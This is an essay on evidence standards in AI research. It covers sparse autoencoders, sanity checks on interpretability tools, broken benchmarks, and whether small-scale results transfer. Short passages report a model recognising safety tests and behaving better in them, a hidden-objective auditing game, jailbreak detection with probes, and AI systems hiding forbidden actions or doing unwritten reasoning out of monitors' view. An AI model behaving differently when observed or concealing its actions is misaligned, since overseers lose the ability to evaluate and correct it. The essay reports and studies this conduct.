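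This record counts against interpretability tools but not against instruments in general, since He and colleagues depended on a measurement, as did DeepSeek. The record is also an unfair test, because far more people have worked on improving models than on looking inside them. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, the study of networks' internal mechanisms grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Many of them aren't trying to raise performance. Anthropic's interpretability team, writing in its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, gives the purpose as "to better plan for a future of safe AI". Companies may also not disclose readings that helped them.

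The two kinds of advance are also hard to separate. The Yale students who set the May 2026 NanoGPT record started from an observation about what attention outputs contain, which someone had made by looking inside a model.

### How sparse autoencoders work

A better test of interpretability tools is to compare them with simpler methods on a practical task. Researchers have done this most thoroughly with sparse autoencoders, the tool the field invested in most heavily.

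Sparse autoencoders address the problem of neurons with several unrelated meanings. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) attribute such neurons to networks having more features to represent than neurons. A network can fit the features in by giving each one its own direction in a layer's activity, spread over many neurons. This works as long as few features are active at once, because the directions then rarely interfere with each other.

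The autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It takes the layer's activity x, a list of numbers, and calculates a much longer list f:

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the original activity from the list:

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

In the basic version, training adjusts the weights to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the reconstructed activity. The second penalises large entries in f, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a less accurate reconstruction. Researchers don't specify the features in advance, so they have to work out afterwards what each one means.

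In October 2023, Anthropic used this method to turn a layer of 512 neurons into about 4,000 features, many of which had a clear meaning, such as DNA sequences or legal text. By May 2024, it had extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Other laboratories took up the method, hoping the features were the concepts models actually use.

### Tests against simpler methods

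In January 2025 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues at Stanford released AxBench, a benchmark with two kinds of task. In detection, a method must identify which passages contain a given concept. In steering, it must make a model include the concept in its answers while still following instructions and writing fluently. The tests covered 500 concepts on two of Google's open Gemma 2 models.

The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a passage containing the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Sparse autoencoders averaged 0.70. Subtracting average activities, the same calculation that produces a persona vector, scored 0.94. On steering, which was scored out of 2, the autoencoders got 0.17, subtraction got 0.24, and asking the model in the prompt got 0.89. The concepts came from labels on the autoencoders' features, which should have given the autoencoders an advantage.

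Some of the weakness came from the labels, which a program had generated from the text that activated each feature. A feature that responds to a concept doesn't necessarily cause the model to write about it. When Dana Arad and colleagues later chose features by their effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold, making autoencoders competitive with some trained methods.

Google DeepMind published its own negative results in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts to a nine-billion-weight Gemma model. Some prompts contained jailbreaks (text meant to get around a model's refusal to help). They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. Some test prompts looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

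The researchers compared a dense linear probe, which uses all the numbers in the model's activity, with a sparse probe, which uses only a few autoencoder features. They expected the sparse probe to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier with a few meaningful inputs has less opportunity to fit coincidences in the training data.

The dense probe was nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A sparse probe with one feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, it did well on prompts like those in training but worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A dense probe also did worse when given the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activity, so the autoencoder had lost information relevant to harmful intent.

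The autoencoders did help in one way, by quickly revealing accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as prompts that ended in brackets. The researchers removed these differences, which a probe might otherwise have learned to detect. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, matched this kind of result using simple methods without autoencoders. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that autoencoders repeatedly looked promising, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers tried hard to find a good alternative.

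Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argues that the DeepMind experiment tested an idea about how classifiers generalise, because even an autoencoder that divided a model's activity perfectly into human concepts might not make a better classifier on new data. He therefore sees the experiment's failure as a disappointment for interpretability in general as much as for autoencoders. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the team had changed its mind because of many results together, and that if autoencoders were as good as people had hoped, good uses for them shouldn't have been so hard to find.

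Marks thinks interpretability is more promising when someone knows what is wrong with a network but lacks the data to fix it. He and his colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses. It mostly learned to detect gender. They went through the autoencoder features that the classifier relied on and switched off those that seemed to be about gender. Accuracy on a balanced set of biographies rose from about 62% to 88%, and to 93% after some retraining. They had made the network better by looking inside it, without any examples of female professors or male nurses. But Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well.

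### How the field responded

DeepMind's team made research on autoencoders a lower priority, and in December 2025 set out a different approach. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say they spent much of 2024 improving how accurately autoencoders reconstructed a model's activity for a given number of active features. Accuracy improved, but nobody knew how accurate a reconstruction had to be to be useful. They learned much more once they tested the autoencoders on specific tasks.

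They now recommend choosing a "proxy task", an objective task on today's models that tracks the real goal, and trying the simplest methods first: prompting the model, reading its written reasoning, or training a probe. They recommend designing something more complicated only if these fail. The team still welcomes work that starts from curiosity, but aims to spend about two weeks on it before looking for a task that tests whether the finding is useful. They also warn that a method can do well on a proxy task for the wrong reasons, as when a lie detector that catches only open admissions passes a test made of open admissions but would miss real deception.

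Their main example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the company ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and recorded a rate of 0%. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in the model's activity associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did no better. The intervention made the test more accurate but did not improve the model itself, though developers need to detect a fault before they can fix it.

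In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says autoencoders are "actually pretty great" at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but do worse than simple methods when researchers already know which concept they want to find. This fits the comparison with the microscope, which also revealed things nobody was looking for. But few people have compared autoencoders with other tools for discovery, so it isn't established that they are the best one.

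A June 2026 item in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still calls sparse autoencoders valuable. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists the attempt at complete understanding as one of six current approaches, alongside pragmatic work.

Anthropic's team, however, has moved in the same direction as DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly for a full account of how networks work, broken down into parts that people can interpret. Over the past year it has turned mostly to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, as well as to describing models at other levels of detail. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who monitor only the text may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better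 than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what was happening inside the model at the time.

Both teams now judge their tools by results on practical tasks, which should make failures obvious sooner. But the tasks they chose involve detecting and controlling bad behaviour. If interpretability could also help people build more capable networks, their work probably wouldn't show it.

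### A comparison that would settle the matter

Neither the four cases nor the negative results have a control group. Nobody knows how soon Zeiler and Fergus would have found smaller filters without their pictures, or what DeepMind's researchers would have achieved if they had spent 2024 on something else. A fair comparison would give matched teams the same problem but give only some of them interpretability tools.

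The closest thing to a test of this so far is a game that Marks and colleagues described in March 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what it was. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and failed. This is weak evidence that looking inside the model helped, because only one team lacked access and the other three had the training data as well as the weights. Marks later noted that searching the training data by meaning was a good way to find the objective without looking inside the model.

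To test whether interpretability tools help teams build better networks, an experimenter could give every team the same starting network, computing budget and deadline, and randomly choose which teams get the tools. Each team's score would be its network's loss on held-out text after a fixed amount of training. Time and computing power used on the tools would have to count toward each team's limits, because the other teams could use theirs for more trials.

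Such an experiment needs many teams. Suppose that teams typically improve training speed by about 20%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and that the tools add 5. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenter needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (10/5)² ≈ 63

teams in each group. No laboratory will assign 126 groups of researchers to this, but it could use AI agents. Karpathy's agent works overnight on one GPU, so 126 sessions would be affordable, and half of the agents could have probes and feature viewers as well as the loss. The agents would have to be competent with those tools, or the result would measure their lack of practice.

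Five-minute runs would also favour trial and error, since an agent can test an idea about as quickly as it can look inside the network. The experimenter should therefore repeat the comparison with runs of several hours and several days. If looking inside the network mainly substitutes for slow experiments, as the 12-day runs suggest, the tools' advantage should grow with the length of the run.

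## Can the instruments' readings be trusted?

Tools for looking inside a network are useful only if their readings depend on what the network has learned. Brain researchers have had similar doubts about their scanners, and one group investigated by scanning a dead fish.

### The salmon in the scanner

Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner for their 2009 study, *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what each person was feeling.

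The scanner measures changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks, called voxels. For each voxel, the researchers tested whether the signal differed between the photographs and the rest periods. They used a common threshold, p < 0.001, meaning chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand tests. A cluster of voxels in the salmon's brain cavity passed, as did a smaller cluster in its spinal column.

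That threshold is strict for one test, but a typical scan contains about 130,000 voxels, so around 130 will pass by chance even if nothing is happening. The simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0000004. This is often too strict, because the signals in neighbouring voxels tend to rise and fall together. Bennett and colleagues used two less strict corrections, and the salmon's apparent brain activity disappeared under both.

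All the main software packages for brain scans already included such corrections. Even so, 67 of 260 relevant studies in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 hadn't used them, and 33 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session hadn't either.

### Readings from networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that AI researchers make similar mistakes. Instead of a fish, its experiment used BERT, a Google language model, with random numbers in place of its trained weights. The researchers gave this network 300 sentences from film reviews, each positive or negative, and checked whether its internal activity correlated with the sentiment. Several parts of the activity did at the 5% threshold. Correcting for the number of tests would probably remove those correlations, as it did for the salmon.

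A probe trained on the same activity also did better than chance, and this is a harder problem because the effect can be real. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so the word "awful" still produces a distinctive pattern that a probe can learn to recognise. The probe has then found information that was already in the sentence, and its success isn't evidence of what BERT learned in training.

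One way to check a tool is to compare its output on a trained network and on a randomised copy. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) did this with saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that mattered most to a network's decision. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the network's score for a label such as "bird" would change if each pixel changed slightly. The researchers randomised a trained image network's weights one block at a time, starting at the output end. The gradient maps changed, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map even when every weight was random.

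They also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit in an image of a handwritten zero. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a trained network. People had often judged saliency maps by whether they looked right, so a map that only outlined a bird could pass.

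Guided Backpropagation is based on the tool that Zeiler and Fergus used to find AlexNet's faulty filters. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis which found that, under certain conditions, both methods partly reconstruct the input image whatever the network's weights are. This casts some doubt on the aliasing that Zeiler and Fergus saw in the second layer. The evidence for their repair is stronger, because they could view the first-layer filters directly and the new network made fewer errors.

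A method that fails the test can still be useful. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the test's result depends on the task. When an image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. A method that merely outlines objects will seem to have found the right one if the image contains only one.

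### Interpretable features without learning

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Researchers often use a language model to score how interpretable an autoencoder's features are. The model reads passages on which a feature is active, describes the feature, and then uses the description to predict which other words activate it. If the predictions are good, the feature counts as interpretable.

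In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on randomised copies of them. For the largest model, the automated interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell to nearly chance only in a control that gave each word a new random code every time it appeared. This suggests that the scores depend largely on each word having a consistent code, which a random network preserves.

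Features in the trained model differed from those in the untrained and randomised models more than the average scores suggested. One feature in an untrained model responded to "trainers" whether the word meant tennis coaches, running shoes or medical training equipment. Another, in a randomised model, responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. In the trained model, features in later layers were less tied to single words, and some responded to many words with a common meaning. The gap in scores was wider for smaller models. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing real in trained networks.

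*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four designs of autoencoder on artificial data whose true features were known. The features were 3,200 random directions, some far more common than others, and each data point was a list of 100 numbers made by adding together about 20 of them. All four designs reproduced the data fairly well, accounting for 71% of its variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the best recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, the best design found 99.9% of them, while another found just 3 of the 3,200 but still accounted for about 67% of the variation. An accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

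The researchers then trained autoencoders on Gemma 2, a real language model, while keeping part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. The best restricted versions did about as well as ordinary autoencoders. They scored 0.87 on interpretability, where ordinary ones scored 0.90, and 0.73 on a test of editing facts, where ordinary ones scored 0.72.

This result is less damning than it sounds, because the versions that did best let each feature's direction turn up to 37° from its random start. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√2304, or 0.02, where 1 means identical. A feature that turned 37° towards a useful direction would reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with it, so these autoencoders could still learn a great deal. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the editing score fell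 to about 0.6.

The evidence is stronger against another common score, which measures how well a single feature picks out a concept such as a product type. Autoencoders with completely frozen directions could match ordinary ones on this measure, with a score of 0.70. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will fit almost any concept by luck.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Even an accurate reading can lead to a wrong conclusion. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the methods of brain research to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Engineers understand this chip completely, so the researchers could check their findings against how it actually works. They used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors while the chip started up the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

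Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording did the same with the chip, disabling one transistor at a time. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered for only one or two games. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, and some games needed a job that others didn't. A researcher who didn't know how the chip worked might wrongly conclude that a transistor needed only for *Donkey Kong* was specialized for that game.

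They also found transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none of those they examined had a direct role in setting it. Other methods did better. One recovered the chip's clock signal and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Another correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in one game it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

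Disabling those transistors really did stop *Donkey Kong*, whereas the salmon's apparent brain activity was a product of chance. But a part's function isn't necessarily whatever fails without it, and researchers who run ablations on neural networks can wrongly assume that it is.

Jonas and Kording admit that a chip is very different from a brain. They also think they would have learned more from the damage experiments if the chip had been repeating one simple operation instead of starting a whole game. AI researchers can arrange this more easily than neuroscientists can, because they choose the network's input.

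### When the benchmark is wrong

Researchers rely on benchmarks more than on any interpretability tool, and benchmarks can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems that OpenAI released in 2024, after experts checked 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and removed the faulty ones. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited problems.

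Most of the faults were in the tests that decide whether a model's fix is correct. In one problem, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. A model could fix the bug and still fail because it had chosen another name. Other tests checked for changes that the description didn't include.

About 82 of the problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If a model can't solve any of them fairly, its highest legitimate score is about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the faulty problems may have accounted for much of the gap to 100%.

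Contamination made the scores even harder to interpret. The problems come from public code, which AI companies train on, so a model's training data may include the answers. OpenAI used one model to prompt three others about the benchmark, and all three reproduced details of some problems or their solutions. Given only a problem's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the description and the exact fix. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. For one of them, its written reasoning included a setting that the tests required but the description didn't explain.

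OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best score had still risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so models must have been passing some of the broken tasks. They could do this because some tests accept incomplete fixes. The earlier audit was unlikely to find such tests because it covered only problems that a model often failed.

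A benchmark can also measure something other than what its name suggests. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether one follows from the other. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2018 finding that models could often get the answer right on popular datasets after reading only one of the sentences, because its wording gave the answer away. Later work found that models trained on both sentences didn't necessarily use this shortcut, so the presence of a shortcut in a dataset doesn't prove that a model relies on it.

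In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used statistical methods to compare models. On a benchmark with 500 problems, a score of 80% has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 percentage points, so a lead of one or two points could easily be luck.

### Testing a probe

Suppose a researcher thinks one layer of a language model represents whether a film review is positive. They collect 1,000 sentences, half of them positive, and record the layer's activity x for each. They train a probe that classifies a sentence as positive when w · x + b is greater than zero, with w and b chosen to fit the data. On sentences held back from training, the probe is right 78% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, with a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the result is almost 18 standard errors better than chance.

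The researcher should next randomise the model's weights, say 20 times, and train a new probe on each random copy. If r of the B random copies do at least as well as the real model, the probability of such a result from a random network is about

p = (1 + r) / (1 + B)

If three of the 20 copies score 78% or more, p is 4/21, or 0.19. The researcher then has no good evidence that training put the information there, despite those 18 standard errors. With 20 copies, p can't be lower than 1/21, or 0.048, so a researcher using the 5% threshold needs about 20 copies.

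*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports this test on BERT with 100 random copies. For sentiment, probes on all the trained layers easily beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers passed. Another test used place names and a small Pythia model. A probe on the model's word codes, before any layer had processed them, explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to 38%, and the trained model's final layers did clearly better than that. The model had learned something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

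If the probe passes, the researcher can remove the direction w from the activity and ask the model to rate the film, to test whether the model uses the information. If removing w changes the ratings no more than removing a random direction does, the model probably doesn't rely on the information.

Interventions can mislead when two parts of a network do the same job. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a tiny example. Two parts, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. One researcher switches off B, sees that the output is still correct and concludes that A is the mechanism. Another switches off A and concludes that it is B. They need an experiment for which their explanations predict different results. If they force A to 1 when the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which the B explanation can't account for. Forcing B to 1 rules out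 the A explanation in the same way.

The researcher can also plant a known answer, as Korznikov and colleagues did. For example, the researcher could train a small model on artificial reviews in which a secret rule decides the sentiment, then check whether the probe finds the rule. A method that fails this test probably shouldn't be trusted on a large model. Passing is weaker evidence, because real networks are messier.

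Finally, the explanation should predict what happens in new cases. Lee and colleagues imagine a neuron in a translation model that is active whenever a sentence mentions a male doctor. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, nobody can tell whether the neuron stands for "doctor" or "male". A sentence about a female doctor would distinguish the two. A phrase like "not bad at all" would be a good test for the sentiment probe, because a probe that only recognises negative words will get it wrong.

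### Scoring the methods

Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods on three standards. A claim is falsifiable if some test could prove it wrong, reproducible if repeated runs and slightly different conditions give the same answer, and predictive if it correctly forecasts how the model will behave in new situations.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
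| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model must first identify concepts that experts have chosen, such as signs of arthritis in an X-ray, and base its answer on them. If the model misidentifies a concept, an expert can correct it and see whether the answer improves, so claims about the model are easy to test. But the concepts rarely carry over to other tasks. Autoencoders' features are hard to reproduce. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points, and in one large case the autoencoders shared only about 30% of their features.

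These ratings are judgements based on earlier research, and two of them are debatable. Probes may well be reproducible, but a probe on a randomised BERT can produce the same misleading result every time. Attention maps fail all three standards, yet they led Xiao and colleagues to discover attention sinks and correctly predict which tokens a model needs to keep. Whether a claim can be falsified seems to depend at least as much on what the researcher does next as on the tool.

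### Were early telescopes any better?

Defenders of these tools can reply that instruments in other sciences were also unreliable at first. In 1610, Galileo saw Saturn through his telescope as three separate bodies, but two years later he could no longer see the outer two. In the 1650s, Christiaan Huygens used better telescopes to work out that Saturn has a ring, which almost disappears when seen edge-on. Astronomers would have learned far less if they had waited for an error-free telescope.

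This is a reasonable argument for continuing to use imperfect tools, but use alone doesn't improve them. Neuroscientists had been using functional MRI for well over a decade when Bennett and colleagues scanned the salmon, and some of the method's faults were found only because people looked for them. In 2016, Anders Eklund and colleagues found that widely used statistical methods for analysing fMRI data produced too many false positives. Belief in Blondlot's N-rays never recovered after a visitor secretly removed part of the apparatus, a check much like randomising a network.

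Early telescopes were also easier to check than many interpretability tools are. In 1609 Galileo showed Venetian senators ships that were too far away to see with the naked eye, and the senators could confirm the sightings by waiting for the ships to arrive. Nobody can check a feature in a large language model so directly. AI researchers can make up for this with tests that use randomised networks and planted answers, which take far fewer resources than anything a neuroscientist could do to a brain. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, some controls need no more computation than running the model once.

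The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses, from its statistical requirements. In such work, researchers can tolerate a less reliable tool when the next experiment is short. If one in four of a tool's suggestions is right, a researcher will test four on average to find a right one. With five-minute runs, that takes 20 minutes, and the false leads hardly matter. With the 12-day runs that Zeiler and Fergus needed, it takes 48 days, and a day of controls beforehand would save time overall even if it ruled out only one false lead.

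## Do results from small, quick experiments hold at full scale?

AI companies can afford only a few full-sized training runs, so they choose most of their methods with proxy experiments, which are small or short experiments meant to predict the result of a large one. Even an accurately measured result from a five-minute run may not hold for a model that takes months to train. The result may be due to chance, or the effect may be real but occur only in small models.

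### The winner's curse

Suppose a researcher tests 20 changes that have no effect and measures each difference with a standard error of 0.3 points. On average, the best of the 20 results will be 1.87 standard errors above zero, so that change will appear to improve the score by about 0.56 points. People who repeat the test on that change will, on average, find no improvement.

Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder at an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth. D. Sculley and colleagues at Google argued in a 2018 paper, *Winner's Curse?*, that machine learning was producing results faster than it was improving its standards of evidence, and that this had sometimes slowed progress.

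The curse also inflates the measured gains from changes that do work. Suppose the true effects of a researcher's ideas vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and the measurement error is still 0.3 points. On average, 0.2²/(0.2² + 0.3²), or 31%, of a measured difference is real. A change that seems to add 0.6 points probably adds about 0.2.

Running each change nine times reduces the standard error to 0.1, so the best of 20 worthless changes looks only 0.19 points better. Retesting only the winner and ignoring its first score takes fewer runs. Karpathy did something like this when he applied his agent's successful changes to a larger model and found that they still helped.

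*A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) notes that competition over standard datasets may tempt researchers to publish only their best run. It proposes reporting the expected best of a fixed number of runs, because someone who trains 50 models has more chances of a lucky result than someone who trains five.

Repeating an experiment doesn't expose an unfair comparison. In *Research for Practice*, Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt complain that papers often credit a new design with gains that came from other changes, such as more careful tuning, and leave out the ablations that would show this. One of their examples is the LSTM, a recurrent network from the 1990s. In 2017, Gábor Melis and colleagues tuned its settings properly and found that it beat several newer designs that had supposedly overtaken it. Repeating the earlier comparisons would have given the same result,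 because the LSTM was badly tuned in all of them.

### Changes to the Transformer

Google researchers tested about 50 variants of the Transformer for *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021). They rebuilt every variant in one codebase, with a standard model of 223 million weights, and scored it on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation. Most variants made no meaningful difference. The ones that helped were mostly changes that were minor, made the model larger or slower, or had been invented in that same codebase. The gated layers whose success Shazeer attributed to "divine benevolence" were among the changes that helped.

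The researchers used the same settings throughout, so the techniques that failed may have needed different ones. They tried 25 configurations of one that failed, the Universal Transformer. This lowered its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the ordinary Transformer's 2.182. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied said it was correct.

These experiments tested whether results carry over to other code and other tasks, not to larger models. But they also show how well a short run predicts a long one, because the researchers recorded the loss one eighth of the way through training as well as at the end. For most variants, the two readings broadly agree. One exception is mixture of softmaxes, which was clearly behind the standard model at the early reading (a loss of 2.227 against 2.182) but ahead at the end (1.821 against 1.838). Another is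 transparent attention, which was level with the standard model early on but finished behind it, so a researcher who stopped at the early reading would have chosen the worse of these two variants.

A team at Tencent repeated the exercise with 19 newer modifications and larger models in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026). They trained the standard model three times to measure the noise, and found that its average accuracy on 12 benchmarks varied by about 0.2 points. At 1.2 billion weights, six modifications beat the standard model by more than twice that amount. Only two remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests: Softpick, which added 0.9 points, and HybridNorm, which added 0.7.

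The team then moved up to models with three billion weights. HybridNorm broke down in all three attempts, between steps 2,800 and 3,500. Each modification that finished training helped or hurt as it had in the smaller test, but the ranking of the helpful ones changed completely. The smaller test was therefore a decent guide to whether a change would help, but useless for predicting which would help most.

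Loss predicted accuracy poorly for some of these changes. One of them, sigmoid attention, raised the loss by only 2.4% but cut accuracy by 16 points.

The gate that Alibaba built into Qwen3-Next also showed no clear benefit. Combined with another modification, it added 0.3 points, which is within the noise. Alibaba had trained on up to 150 times as many tokens, so the gate may help more in longer runs, or the Tencent test may have been too noisy to detect its benefit. Zhao and colleagues tuned none of the modifications individually, and HybridNorm might have survived with a lower learning rate. They also ran most modifications only once, and their estimate of the noise is rough because it comes from three runs.

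### Does Muon's advantage shrink?

Researchers have tested optimizers more thoroughly, because a faster one would save every laboratory money. The usual choice is AdamW, a version of Adam, and researchers have often claimed that their alternatives are up to twice as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten rivals, including Muon, and tuned each one separately.

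Much of new optimizers' claimed advantage over AdamW came from weak baselines. Several papers had copied AdamW's settings from GPT-3. Tuning just the learning rate made a model with 100 million weights train twice as fast, so a new optimizer could appear to double the speed without being any better than AdamW. Against well-tuned AdamW, no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast. The speedup shrank as models grew, to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion weights, and a scaling law fitted to the results predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at seven billion.

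If this is right, quick contests like the NanoGPT speedrun favour methods that suit small models. But later work suggests that the advantage shrank partly because of how researchers adjusted the settings for larger models. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) scaled the learning rate and the weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights during training) with the width of the network. Muon then stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. When they left the settings unchanged, the advantage quickly disappeared.

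Such comparisons are easy to skew because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Qiu and colleagues point out that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute, so a slightly wrong learning rate can easily hide a real improvement or suggest a false one.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes another remedy. Its method, Hyperball, holds the overall size of each grid of weights constant and makes every update a fixed fraction of that size. With Hyperball, Muon's advantage at 1.2 billion weights was 20–30% instead of about 10%. The paper also reports a lower loss than AdamW's at eight billion weights, but that comparison is less careful because both runs used hand-picked settings.

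Muon has since worked in much larger models. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, that reached a lower loss with Muon than with AdamW, even though Muon's batches were twice as large. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with Muon. Jordan developed the optimizer on models small enough to train in minutes, and it was still useful at full scale, though nobody could have predicted from those short runs how useful it would be.

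The size of the advantage also depends on whether researchers measure it in steps, data or time. In *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026), Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW in the same number of steps at every size from 1.3 to 15 billion weights. But each Muon step took longer, and AdamW reached the intermediate loss levels in less time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) reports that Muon won all 20 comparisons on equal amounts of data, but AdamW won on training time for language models. Muon's own calculations took up more than half of the training time in that paper's code but added less than 2% in Jordan's, so the slowdown is largely an engineering problem.

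### Gains that grow with scale

A small test can also reject a method that would have been excellent at full size. Suppose method A has an avoidable loss (the part that a better model could remove) of 2.0 in a small test, and each tenfold increase in compute cuts it by 10%. Method B's avoidable loss starts at 2.1 but falls by 15% each time. B loses the small test, narrowly leads after one tenfold increase, and after four has an avoidable loss of 1.10, compared with 1.31 for A.

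The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM seems to grow with scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small versions of both, with between 1.6 and 29 million weights. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating from these results, they estimate a gap of about 77 times at the scale of 2017 models and several hundred times by 2023.

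The cause is probably how the two networks use earlier text. An LSTM compresses the earlier text into a summary of fixed size, while a Transformer can access each token in it. In 2020 Kaplan and his colleagues found that LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage about as well as Transformers, but fell behind on later ones. A better model can gain more from distant text, so this weakness matters more as models improve.

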